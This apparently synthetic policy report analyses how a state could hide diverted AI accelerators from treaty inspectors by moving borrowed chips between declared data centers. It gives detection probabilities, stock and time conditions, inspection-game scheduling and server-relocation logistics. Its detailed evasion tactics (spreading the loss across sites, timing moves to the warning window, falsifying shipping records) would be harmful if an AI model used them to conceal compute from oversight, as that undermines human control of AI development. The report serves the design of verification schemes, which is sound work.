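# Moving AI chips between data centers to hide missing ones from inspectors

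## How inspectors would count AI chips, and how moving chips could mislead them

An international AI agreement could require governments to declare how many AI chips they hold and where. Inspectors would visit some of the declared sites and check that the chips are there. A government that had secretly removed chips could bring in replacements from another data center before the inspectors arrived, then move the same replacements to the next site before the inspectors got there. The inspectors would count some chips more than once and find none missing. Whether this could work depends mainly on how long the move takes, how much warning the government gets, and whether inspectors can tell one chip from another.

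### Accelerators, servers and racks

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI systems. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) made for data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. Operators usually buy them in servers, computers that each hold several accelerators (eight in a common H100 model), and mount the servers in cabinets called racks. Some newer products come as a complete rack, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 accelerators. Under an agreement, inspectors would count accelerators, but a crew in a hurry would usually move servers or whole racks.

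Governments that want to limit AI development have practical reasons to start with AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that leading AI systems need highly specialized chips, that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and that a state can deny others access to them. Inspectors also often need to know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. If an agreement capped the amount of computation in a single training run (the process that fits an AI system to data), inspectors could hardly enforce the cap on machines they had not located.

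How many missing chips would matter depends on the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on uses that occupy thousands of accelerators for several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a far stricter draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that favors halting the development of AI far more capable than people. It would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility, and it would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit. By the same arithmetic, 60 would need about six and a half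 months, so under rules this strict even a few dozen accelerators would be worth hiding.

### The steps of a sampled inspection

The basic procedure needs no new technology. In Scher and Thiergart's description, each state reports the data centers that house its accelerators, counts the accelerators in each, and keeps the figures current in a registry. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the expected chips is present. A declared site is a data center or store that a state has reported in this way, with its chip count. The MIRI draft would give states 120 days to file a first register of the location, type and quantity of their chips, with any available serial numbers. States would have to update it at least every 90 days. If a state must also commit to a list of the serial numbers at each site before inspectors choose which sites to visit, inspectors can check individual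 chips against that list.

Next, the inspectors choose sites. Visiting all of them would be expensive, so they pick some, preferably in a way the state cannot predict. The MIRI draft would help by forbidding states to scatter chips across more locations than inspectors could feasibly monitor. The state learns which site the inspectors have picked by the time they arrive, if not sooner. The warning time runs from when the state learns this until chips can no longer enter the site unseen. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Even if they named their destination only on landing, a 12-hour journey could give the state half a day's warning.

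*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of an inspection inside a data center, in the context of US export controls. The company first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. On site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the records and read the serial numbers of a random sample. They also test whether the equipment works, check for tampered labels, and take photographs that record the time and place. They then report every discrepancy. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but too costly for routine use. Requesting documents beforehand also warns the company that a visit is coming, which could give it time to borrow chips from another data center.

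Sampling works well for detecting a shortfall, meaning declared chips that are missing from a site. Suppose a site declares 100 accelerators and 20 are missing. If inspectors pick ten positions at random from the rack map and ask to see the accelerator in each, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty position. If the state fills the 20 positions with other accelerators for the day, inspectors can detect the shortfall only by checking which accelerators they are looking at.

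### The same chips counted three times

Suppose a state declares 100 accelerators at each of three sites, A, B and C. It then diverts 20 from each site, meaning that it secretly takes these declared chips away for use elsewhere. Each site now holds 80, and the 60 missing accelerators are running somewhere the inspectors do not know about. The inspectors visit A on Monday, B on Wednesday and C on Friday. Before Monday, the state brings 20 accelerators to A from a fourth declared site that is not on the route. After the inspectors leave A, a crew drives the same 20 to B, and after Wednesday's count it drives them to C.

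| Visit | Accelerators still at the site | Borrowed for the visit | Inspectors' count | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Monday | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| B, Wednesday | 80 | the same 20 | 100 | 100 |
| C, Friday | 80 | the same 20 | 100 | 100 |
| All three | 240 | 20 different accelerators | 300 | 300 |

The inspectors have counted 300 accelerators but seen only 260 different ones. Three teams counting at the same time would have found 40 too few, because the borrowed batch can fill the gap at only one data center at a time.

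The state doesn't need the fourth site or any reserve of accelerators. Before inspectors visit site A, it can move 20 of site B's remaining 80 accelerators there. It can return them afterwards, then move 20 from site C to B before inspectors visit B. The three sites' counts would add up to 300, even though they hold only 240 accelerators.

One assumption in this example is that the inspectors count accelerators without identifying them. If they checked serial numbers against a list for each site, they would notice the 20 borrowed chips unless the state had relabeled them. Attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it, would be harder to fake than a label.

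The other assumption is that the state can finish each move in time. Relocation time is the time needed to remove chips from one site, carry them to another and get them ready to pass inspection there. The preparation depends on what the inspectors ask for. Servers stacked in a storeroom may satisfy an inspector who only counts them, but if the inspector wants to see them running, the crew must first install, connect and cool them. For a surprise visit, borrowing works only if relocation time is shorter than warning time. If the state knows the schedule weeks ahead, as in the example, it only has to finish each move between one visit and the next. Negotiators could also shorten the warning time with a movement freeze, a rule that no items of the kind being inspected may enter or leave a site once inspectors have named it. This works only if somebody can check whether the state obeys.

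### How borrowing differs from other forms of concealment

Nuclear inspectors already have a name for this maneuver. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, defines its working terms in the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary*. Under "concealment methods", meaning actions that make it less likely that inspectors will detect a diversion, the IAEA (2022) gives these examples:

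- tampering with the agency's surveillance and containment measures, or interfering with its accounting of nuclear material;
- falsifying records and reports, for instance by overstating how much material has left a facility or understating how much has arrived;
- at plants that handle material in bulk, hiding the loss among unexplained differences in the accounts;
- borrowing material from other facilities in the state to replace what is missing "for the duration of an IAEA inspection";
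- replacing missing items with others of lower strategic value, such as dummy fuel assemblies;
- creating obstacles to inspectors' access.

The glossary has no legal status, and it concerns nuclear material, so it applies to chips only by analogy. The analogy is close for fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count one by one, as they would count chips. It fails for plants that handle material in bulk, because an operator there can blame a missing kilogram of powder on imprecise measurement but could not explain a missing server that way.

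The separate entry for borrowing is useful because a borrowed chip is genuine. An inspector can expose a dummy by trying to switch it on, but a borrowed chip would pass that test because it works. US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas in place of servers they had already shipped to China. To detect a borrowed chip, inspectors need evidence of its identity, of its movement between sites, or of its absence from the site that lent it.

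A state would probably combine methods. Moving chips by truck creates shipping records, so a state that borrows chips from another data center may also have to falsify those records. Guards could also keep inspectors waiting at the gate for three hours, which would give the state that much more time to move chips.

The number of servers a state must borrow for an inspection also depends on how it diverted the chips. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a large amount at once, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts over time. Similarly, a state that plans to borrow servers can spread the loss over several sites so that it needs fewer for each visit. With eight accelerators per server, each site in the example needs three extra servers on the day of the visit. If the state had taken all 60 accelerators from A, it would need eight extra servers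 there.

Borrowing is also distinct from running a secret data center. Baker and colleagues treat accounting for the use of known data centers as a separate task from establishing that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Borrowing hides missing chips from a count at a known site. Those chips may well end up at a secret site, but a state could also fill a secret site with chips it had never declared. Every declared site would then pass an honest count without the state moving any chips, so even a perfect defense against borrowing would not reveal the undeclared ones.

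Inspectors would still rely heavily on the count at declared sites, because small secret sites are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a data center with the power of 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The 60 accelerators in the example fall in that last range, so inspectors would be more likely to notice that they were missing from A, B and C than to find them.

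### Inspection proposals and chip checks in December 2026

The schemes described above are proposals. No known agreement in force requires states to declare the accelerators at each site and let foreign inspectors count them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposal does not exist.

Their draft forbids rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, but only for small stocks outside declared facilities. For planned transfers generally, it relies on 14 days' notice, approval by the inspecting body, and an opportunity for inspectors to watch. A state that secretly borrowed chips would be breaking the notice rule, but the inspecting body would need some other way to find out. Scher and Thiergart suggest continuous monitoring of the sites if routine visits are too infrequent to reveal that chips have moved.

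The United States and China, whose consent to inspections would matter most, have so far agreed to talk. In September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Earlier that week the US Commerce Department had separately tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the leaders' meeting, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,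 Bessent says* (2026), did not mention inspecting such chips. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work.

Researchers from both countries are further along than their governments. On November 24, 2026, a group of American, Chinese and other specialists published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of how the two states might check each other's commitments. It concludes that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will take more research and testing.

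Existing checks on AI chips serve US export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips from forbidden buyers and countries. In March 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would extend these checks by requiring exported AI chips to carry a means of verifying their location. Avellar and Grunewald expect that methods tested on exports could later help monitor international agreements.

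Export enforcement and treaty verification differ in ways that affect which methods one can borrow from the other. The US government's export records show cumulative shipments, and most buyers have no duty to keep a current inventory for inspectors, so inspectors often have no site list to check against. A state that cheats on a treaty also controls the roads, the customs service and perhaps the data center's staff, so it doesn't have to hide its trucks from the local authorities as a smuggling company does. Scher and Thiergart assume that such a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion.

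There are no treaty inspections of AI chips to study, so the evidence on borrowing has to come from mathematical analysis, engineering data on moving servers and racks, and tests of chip identity and location checks. The rules and record of arms-control and nuclear inspections, along with documented deceptions, add experience from other fields that applies only partly to chips. Calculations without a named source, such as the three-site example, are original to this report.

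## Mathematical analysis: when relocation works and how many sites must be checked at once

Inspectors who visit only some of the declared sites rely on chance to find missing chips. The probability of finding them is easy to calculate if the remaining chips stay where they are. If a state can move chips into the sites that inspectors choose, whether inspectors detect the shortage depends on how many chips the state has elsewhere and how quickly it can move them.

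### Sampling when nothing moves

Suppose a state declares ten sites of equal size, two of them are empty, and inspectors choose three at random. They miss the loss only if all three come from the eight full sites. Their chance of choosing at least one empty site is therefore

1 − (8 × 7 × 6) / (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 53 percent.

Six visits would raise the chance to 87 percent and seven to 93 percent.

Inspectors need far less effort if they can draw individual chips from a national list instead of choosing whole sites. If a share *q* of the chips on a long list is missing, and inspectors ask to see *x* of them at random, the chance that all *x* are present is about (1 − *q*)<sup>*x*</sup>. To find a gap with probability *p*, they need

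*x* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list. With 20 percent of the chips missing, a 90 percent chance of detection requires 10 checks at a single site of 100 chips and 11 on a list of ten million.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied a formula of this kind to AI chips. Shavit's goal was to catch a forbidden training run, so *q* is the share of chips that took part in the run and kept a record of it. That share can be tiny, so inspectors may have to check many chips. With ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 checks per inspector, Shavit estimates a staff of about 232, somewhat fewer than the IAEA's 280 inspectors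 in 2021.

In that scheme the inspector asks for a particular chip by its serial number. An inspector who only counts chips has to assume that a site chosen while empty will still be empty on arrival. If the state can fill any chosen site in time, the 53 percent chance of success in the ten-site example falls to zero. If it can fill one site but not two, inspectors succeed only when they pick both empty sites, which happens in 8 of the 120 possible sets of three, or about 7 percent.

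The drop in the chance of detection matters because inspections are meant to deter cheating as well as discover it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models a state that gains *d* from an undetected violation and loses *b* from a detected one. The state does better by complying when the probability of detection is above *d* / (*b* + *d*). A 53 percent chance of detection therefore deters a state whose gain is up to about 1.14 times the penalty. At 7 percent, the penalty has to be about 14 times the gain, and at zero no penalty is large enough.

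### The stock condition and the time condition

Suppose a state declares *K* sites with *n* chips each, and *s* chips are missing from every site. Inspectors visit *m* sites at once. The state must then find *m* × *s* chips to fill the gaps, and it can take them only from the *K* − *m* sites that nobody is visiting, each of which still holds *n* − *s*. So it needs

*m* × *s* ≤ (*K* − *m*)(*n* − *s*).

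Adding *m*(*n* − *s*) to both sides gives *m* × *n* ≤ *K*(*n* − *s*), or

*m* ≤ *K*(1 − *s*/*n*).

This stock condition means that the chips declared at the visited sites must not outnumber all the chips the state has left. The time condition is that the state can move *m* × *s* chips and make them ready within the warning time.

If ten sites each declare 10,000 chips and 2,000 are missing from each, the state has 80,000 of the 100,000 declared chips left. The stock condition therefore allows it to cover eight simultaneous visits.

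| Sites visited at once | Chips to borrow | Servers, at eight chips each | Chips at the other sites | Average loan from each other site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 250 | 72,000 | 222 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 750 | 56,000 | 857 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1,250 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 16,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 9 | 18,000 | 2,250 | 8,000 | not possible |

If inspectors visit nine sites at once, the state can show at most 80,000 of the 90,000 chips it declared there. One position in nine is empty however it arranges them, so inspectors who check 20 random positions across the nine sites have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty position. If they visit only eight sites, the state can fill every position by emptying the other two sites.

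Visiting nine sites out of ten is close to visiting all of them, and inspectors may need to visit even more if the diversion is smaller. To be sure of finding a gap, they would have to visit all ten sites at once if only 1 percent of the chips were missing, but six if half were missing. A careful state therefore has good reason to keep the diversion small, because it would still have enough chips to fill almost every site.

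### How simultaneous visits strain transport

Three simultaneous visits don't come near the stock limit in this example, but they triple the number of chips that have to travel. How much that helps depends on the state's crews and trucks. Suppose it takes *L* hours before the first borrowed chips are in place and ready, and after that the state can add *r* chips an hour across the whole country. Filling *m* sites then takes about

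*L* + (*m* × *s*) / *r* hours.

Suppose *L* is six hours and *r* is 500 chips an hour. These figures are for easy arithmetic and are not measurements of how long it takes to move servers and racks. The state needs 10 hours to fill one site, 18 hours to fill three and 38 hours to fill eight. With 12 hours' warning, it passes a single visit but fails three simultaneous ones. With 24 hours, it passes in either case. With less than six hours, it fails even a single visit, so the inspectors gain nothing by sending more teams.

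Simultaneous visits to a few sites are useful only within a certain range of warning times, so negotiators who want to rely on them also need short notice. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, states that accepted newer rules agreed to admit nuclear inspectors at two hours' notice instead of 24.

Visiting three sites at once might not even triple the state's burden. The formula treats the crews as one national pool, but each visited site needs only 2,000 chips, no matter how many others are visited. A state that kept a crew and trucks at every site could fill three sites about as fast as one. As the table shows, each lending site would have to send out more chips than a visited site takes in only if inspectors visited more than five sites at once. A state that expected simultaneous visits would probably pay for the extra crews, though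 it would also have to let more people into the secret.

The state can also choose how to distribute the missing chips. It could empty two of ten sites that should hold 10,000 chips each, or remove 2,000 chips from each of the ten, and 20,000 would be missing either way. If inspectors visit three sites at random, the state has to borrow 6,000 chips on average in both cases. It needs exactly 6,000 every time if the loss is spread evenly, but if two sites are empty, it needs none in 47 percent of cases, 10,000 in another 47 percent, and 20,000 in the rest.

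A state that can move 8,000 chips in time should therefore spread the loss across its sites, because it will then always pass. If it can move only 4,000, spreading the loss would leave a shortfall at every simultaneous visit to three sites, while concentrating it gives the state a 47 percent chance of escaping detection. Inspectors who don't know how many chips the state can move in time can't tell which pattern to expect, so they need enough checks at each site to notice a small shortfall and enough sites to find a large one.

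### A parallel from computer security

Computer scientists have studied a similar trick in networks whose members never meet. Such a network may store copies of a file on several strangers' machines, so that the file survives if one machine loses its copy. If one machine poses as several, the copies can all end up on that machine. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines what a network can do about this when no trusted authority vouches for its members. The network can require each supposed member to complete a task that uses scarce resources, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit, so that one machine could not complete the tasks of ten members.

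Douceur proved that this fails if the tests take place at different times. One machine can then pass as any number of members by reusing the same resources for each test. The state in the three-site example did the same with 20 accelerators at A, B and C.

Simultaneous tests limit how many members one machine can pass as, but a machine with ρ times the resources of the weakest permitted member can still pass as ρ members. In the ten-site example, a state has 80,000 chips and needs 10,000 to make one site look full, so ρ is eight. The state can therefore make at most eight sites look full at once, the same limit that the stock condition gives.

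Douceur also showed that if groups of testers work on separate timetables and then accept one another's findings, even a weak machine can show each group a different identity and have every identity accepted. Two inspectorates that visited data centers on their own schedules and then added up their counts would have the same weakness.

The analogy has limits, most of which favor inspectors. A computer frees its processing power at once, but chips take time to move. Inspectors therefore don't need to arrive at A and B at the same moment, as long as the gap between their visits is shorter than the relocation time. If a crew needs ten hours to get chips from A to B and make them ready, and the count at B begins six hours after the count at A ends, no chip can appear in both counts.

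The machines in Douceur's model also know each other only through messages. The proof excludes direct physical links because such a link would identify a machine. Inspectors, however, can stand in front of the server, and a treaty organization with a register of chips could be the trusted authority that the proof leaves out. Douceur accepts that cryptographic keys built into hardware may defeat the attack if a trusted party vouches for the keys. The result therefore applies in full only to inspectors who count chips without identifying them.

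Douceur's paper describes one exception that inspectors could copy. A network that has given a member data to store can keep requesting new excerpts, and can expel the member if it ever fails to produce one. For chips, this would mean returning unannounced to a site that has just passed. Inspectors who returned to A on Wednesday, while the borrowed accelerators were at B, would find 20 missing. The test is a heavy burden in Douceur's setting because the data fills most of the member's storage. Return visits would burden the state much less because its chips can keep working between counts.

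### When the assumptions fail

The stock condition assumes that all sites are the same size. More generally, a state can hide missing chips if it has at least as many left as it declared at the sites being checked at once. If one campus declared 85,000 of the 100,000 chips and the state had diverted 20,000, inspectors could expose the loss by visiting that campus alone, because only 80,000 chips would remain. Inspectors should visit large sites more often, but they can't neglect small ones. Avenhaus reports that in arms-control models with several groups of targets, the best plan puts more effort where a violator has more to gain, and that violations concentrate there too.

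It also treats all chips as interchangeable. A state can't fill a gap in a hall of GB200 racks with H100 servers if inspectors know what should be there. Only sites with the same hardware can supply the missing chips, so *K* should count only those sites. If three of the ten sites use a particular model and each lacks 20 percent of its chips, the limit is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the state can fill the gaps at two sites at once but not three. Inspectors with three teams would learn more by visiting all the sites that use one model than by choosing three of the ten at random, although they would have to vary the model to stay unpredictable. Checking serial numbers restricts substitution further because it makes each chip distinct.

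Who owns the chips matters less than it may seem. Shavit notes that a government could force several companies to contribute chips to one forbidden training run, and suggests treating all owners as a single large one. Likewise, if a state can order a rival company to lend servers overnight, the state's *K* includes that company's sites.

Spare chips weaken the stock condition further. If the state has *X* chips that inspectors do not know about, the limit becomes *m* × *n* ≤ *K*(*n* − *s*) + *X*. In the ten-site example, 10,000 spare chips would let the state pass nine simultaneous visits, and 20,000 would let it pass all ten. Nobody could rule out a reserve of that size from public information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of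 the other 4.5 million, the data assign about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Many of these chips are surely in ordinary data centers whose owners would declare them under a treaty, but a reserve of 20,000 would be less than half a percent of the 4.5 million.

The diverted chips themselves are the hardest reserve for inspectors to deal with. The stock condition assumes that they are permanently gone, for example because the state sold them abroad. But if they are running in a secret data center two hours away, the state can bring them back for the inspection. It then has all 100,000 declared chips available, so stock no longer limits how many sites it can fill, and even ten simultaneous visits will find no chips missing if the warning is long enough. The inspection would at least interrupt whatever the diverted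 chips were doing.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a check for exported chips that has the same limitation. Officials would pick chips by serial number and require the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office within, for example, 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would help show that the chips were already in the permitted country when the request came, but not that they were in the declared building, because the owner could also send them in time from a secret site in the same country.

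Finally, the two conditions apply only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a replica. Otherwise the state doesn't have to borrow anything.

### Why inspectors should choose sites at random

If inspectors always went to the same three sites, a state could take all 20,000 chips from the other seven and never have to move any for an inspection. If they visited the ten sites in a fixed order, the state would know weeks ahead which site needed replacement chips. Every site therefore needs some chance of a visit each time, including one that inspectors have just left.

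The theory of inspection games, a branch of mathematics that deals with such choices, grew out of arms-control studies in the 1960s (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). An inspection game differs from ordinary quality control because the other side plans its violations around the inspections. Avenhaus illustrates the reasoning with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and the checks would bring in no fines, but if they checked nobody, nobody would pay and checking would become profitable. Neither side can settle on a fixed plan, so each has to randomize. The checks are in balance when the chance of being caught equals the fare divided by the fine, so with a 3-euro fare and a 60-euro fine, inspectors should check one passenger in 20.

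Munich's actual figures were close to this ratio, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that the checks were not really random, since habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check tickets. A state that watches airports and hotels could similarly spot inspectors before they reach a data center.

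The timing of visits needs the same care as the choice of site. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover, against an opponent who sees each visit and knows how many remain. Suppose the inspector has one visit for four months, and the opponent loses as much by being caught as it gains from a successful violation. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second month, 1/3 in the third, and 1 in the fourth. Overall, the visit has a 20 percent chance of falling in each of the first three months and a 40 percent chance of falling in the last. Early visits are less likely because they leave the opponent free to violate in the remaining months.

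Von Stengel also shows that the inspector gains by committing publicly to the random schedule, because the opponent then obeys as long as any visits remain. A treaty with a yearly quota would therefore work better if inspectors always held some visits back. The model fits chips imperfectly, since it concerns violations that inspectors can detect only in the period when they occur. Chips that are missing in one period are still missing in the next, so inspectors have further chances to detect the violation, unless the state can fill the gap for each visit.

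How often inspectors should visit depends partly on what the missing chips could do between visits. The IAEA works from the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) says this ranges from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. The equivalent time for chips can be much shorter. By the MIRI draft's figures, 20,000 H100s working together without loss of performance would reach the draft's limit for a training run in about 14 hours. No realistic schedule of visits could catch such a run before it ended, so the visits would have to deter it through the risk of later discovery.

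A random draw also loses much of its value if the inspectors' journey reveals the result. Suppose they fly 12 hours to an airport two hours' drive from the site and name the site only when they land. If only two of the ten sites are near that airport, the state can start filling both when the flight takes off, which gives it 14 hours instead of two. It needs 4,000 chips instead of 2,000, and the illustrative crews above would need all 14 hours. The stock condition applies to candidate sites just as it does to visited ones, so a state with enough time could fill as many as eight candidates in advance.

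Inspectors can shorten the warning a state actually gets by keeping teams in the country, starting trips from places within reach of many sites, and choosing the site at random only after they have set out. Visits at random hours are harder to arrange. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that if visits can happen at any moment, inspectors could be sent to a facility at 2:17 on a Sunday morning, when it may be impossible to get in. If a treaty limited visits to working hours, the state would need its trucks and crews on standby only during those hours.

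## Engineering evidence: how long it takes to move servers and racks

The speeds used above to test whether a state can finish a move within the warning time were only illustrative. Manufacturers' manuals detail the mass, connections and handling rules of AI hardware but give hardly any handling times, so a better estimate has to combine their specifications with assumptions about labor.

### A 142-kilogram server and a 1.4-tonne rack

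The DGX B200 is an air-cooled server with eight accelerators. NVIDIA lists its maximum mass as 142.4 kg, slightly more than the 130.45 kg it lists for the H100 version. The main alternative is a liquid-cooled rack such as the GB200 NVL72 or its successor, the GB300 NVL72, each with 72 accelerators. The GB200 rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, nine switch trays that link the accelerators, and pipes that carry coolant to every tray (NVIDIA, 2025).

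Lenovo lists masses for the cabinet, trays and management switches of its GB300 rack that add up to about 880 kg, excluding the power shelves, copper cabling and coolant pipes. TechRadar reports that a complete GB200 rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, while Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, a contractor's guide, gives 1.5 tonnes.

| | Air-cooled server (DGX B200) | Liquid-cooled rack (GB200 or GB300 NVL72) |
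|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 | 72 |
| Mass | 142 kg | about 1.4 to 1.5 tonnes |
| Mass per accelerator | 18 kg | 19 to 21 kg |
| Height, width, depth | 44 × 48 × 90 cm | 229 × 60 × 107 cm (GB300) |
| Power | up to 14.3 kW | about 120 kW (GB200) or 135 kW (GB300) |
| Power connections | 6 cords | 6 or 8 power shelves (GB300) |
| Cooling | air | mostly liquid |

The two designs weigh about the same per accelerator, but two or three people with a lift can take out a server, while a full rack needs a clear route through doors and elevators, with a strong enough floor all the way. Introl warns that standard raised floors need reinforcement to carry a full rack.

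But a crew may not have to move the whole rack. Lenovo's compute trays weigh 29 kg each and have quick-disconnect coolant fittings. If a state had diverted only the trays and left the cabinets behind, it could replace 2,000 accelerators by borrowing 500 trays, which weigh 14.5 tonnes in total. Some air-cooled servers also hold their accelerators in a removable unit. Lenovo lists an eight-accelerator server that weighs about 103 kg, of which the removable unit is about 73 kg.

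### From shutdown to restart

Before moving a server, a crew has to stop its workload. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers failures in a large computer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In one incident, a server was out of use for 23 hours while operators let its remaining jobs finish and then rebooted it. In another, a reboot took two minutes. A state in a hurry would stop the jobs and accept the lost work.

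Next, the crew disconnects the machine. A B200 server has six power cords and eight high-speed ports for network cables, plus a few slower ones for management. The compute trays in a GB200 rack have a total of 144 high-speed ports. NVIDIA says to wait three to five minutes for the rack's power supplies to discharge. Lenovo's list of equipment for servicing a GB300 rack includes a pump, an air compressor, two 30-liter coolant tanks and a spill kit. Lenovo ships the racks filled with pressurized nitrogen instead of coolant. Neither company says how long it takes to drain the coolant.

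Removal and packing are slow because the equipment is heavy and fragile. NVIDIA tells staff to use mechanical assistance, pull out only one piece of equipment at a time, and anchor the rack so it cannot tip. A crew moving the whole rack would first have to undo the anchors. Lenovo tells installers to unload a new rack from its pallet by unbolting the front and rear brackets, raising the leveling feet, and attaching a ramp. A crew packing a rack for transport would have to do much of this in reverse.

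At the destination, the crew does the same work in reverse. NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure* recommends mounting servers on rails near the bottom of the rack because of their size and weight. Starting up is quicker, and the waits in NVIDIA's instructions for switching on a GB200 rack for the first time add up to nine minutes. Staff then have to configure the switches and check every link between accelerators, but NVIDIA doesn't say how long this takes.

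None of these steps is exotic. NVIDIA even invites B200 customers to contact its support team for help with moving a server.

### Filling a prepared site takes much less time than building one

The best-known installation time comes from Colossus, the computer that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis with 100,000 NVIDIA accelerators. NVIDIA announced in October 2024 that xAI had built the facility and the computer in 122 days, and that training had begun 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 19-day figure is more relevant to borrowing chips, because a site that has lost some of its chips still has the power, cooling and network for them, and may still have the rails and cables in place.

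Nineteen days is still an imperfect guide to how quickly chips could be moved in secret. NVIDIA did not say how many accelerators were running when training began. If all 100,000 were, xAI installed an average of about 5,300 a day, or 2,000 in about nine hours. The actual rate was probably lower, and xAI had a huge workforce that did not need to hide its work.

Dell's description of its GB300 racks is less specific. According to Tom's Hardware, they arrive assembled and tested so that customers can install them quickly. Like the Colossus figure, this description is about new equipment, which also requires staff to set up the network and software. Borrowed servers would join a working cluster or return to a place where identical ones used to be.

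### Four standards an inspector could apply

Inspectors could open crates and count the chips inside. They could instead require the servers to be mounted in racks, to be powered on, or to work together as a cluster across the whole site.

Servers in crates are the easiest to present, since any dry storeroom with a loading dock will do. Servers in racks must at least be in a data hall, but they don't have to be running. If inspectors want to see them running, the state also needs enough electricity and cooling, because 250 B200 servers can draw up to 3.6 megawatts. Requiring the servers to run also exposes non-working replicas and lets inspectors identify chips by attestation. A crew could still save some work by leaving half the power cords unplugged, because a B200 server starts with only three of its six power supplies working.

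Inspectors could check that the cluster works by asking the operator to run one calculation across all the accelerators at once. The crew would then have to connect every network cable and fix the faults that appear.

An honest operator could also fail a strict inspection, because some servers are usually out of service. Cui and colleagues measured an availability of about 99.4 percent for servers with A100s, an older NVIDIA accelerator, and 99.3 percent for those with H100s. At those rates, about eight of the 1,250 servers at a site with 10,000 accelerators would be out of service at any moment. Inspectors would have to tolerate a few dead servers, and accept crates where the state had declared new deliveries or spares. A gap of 2,000 accelerators would be far too large to explain as dead servers or crated equipment unless the state had declared it in advance.

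### Moving 2,000 or 6,000 chips

Suppose one site has to send another 2,000 accelerators, the number needed for a single visit in the ten-site example, or 6,000, the number needed for three simultaneous visits. At eight accelerators per server, that is 250 or 750 servers, weighing about 36 or 107 tonnes. If weight were the only limit, trucks that carry 20 tonnes could take them in two or six loads. But if each truck has room for 24 pallets, with two servers side by side on each and nothing stacked on top, the state needs six or 16 loads. The same number of accelerators would fill 28 or 84 liquid-cooled racks, which is three or nine loads at ten racks per truck.

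Suppose also that 60 people work at each end, and that each truck leaves when it is full. For servers, the 60 people form 20 crews of three. A crew needs 30 minutes to shut down, disconnect, pack and load one server. At the other end, a crew needs five minutes if it only unloads the server, 30 minutes if it also mounts it, 40 minutes if it also switches it on, and an hour if it must connect every cable. For racks, the 60 people form ten crews of six. A crew needs four hours to prepare and load one rack. At the other end, a crew needs two hours if it only puts the rack in position, six hours if it also gets it running, and eight hours if it must connect it fully.

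All of these labor times are assumptions. With an hour's drive for 50 km, they give the following totals.

| Shipment over 50 km | In crates | In racks | Powered on | Fully connected, before cluster tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips in servers | 7 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| 6,000 chips in servers | 20 hours | 21 hours | 27 hours | 40 hours |
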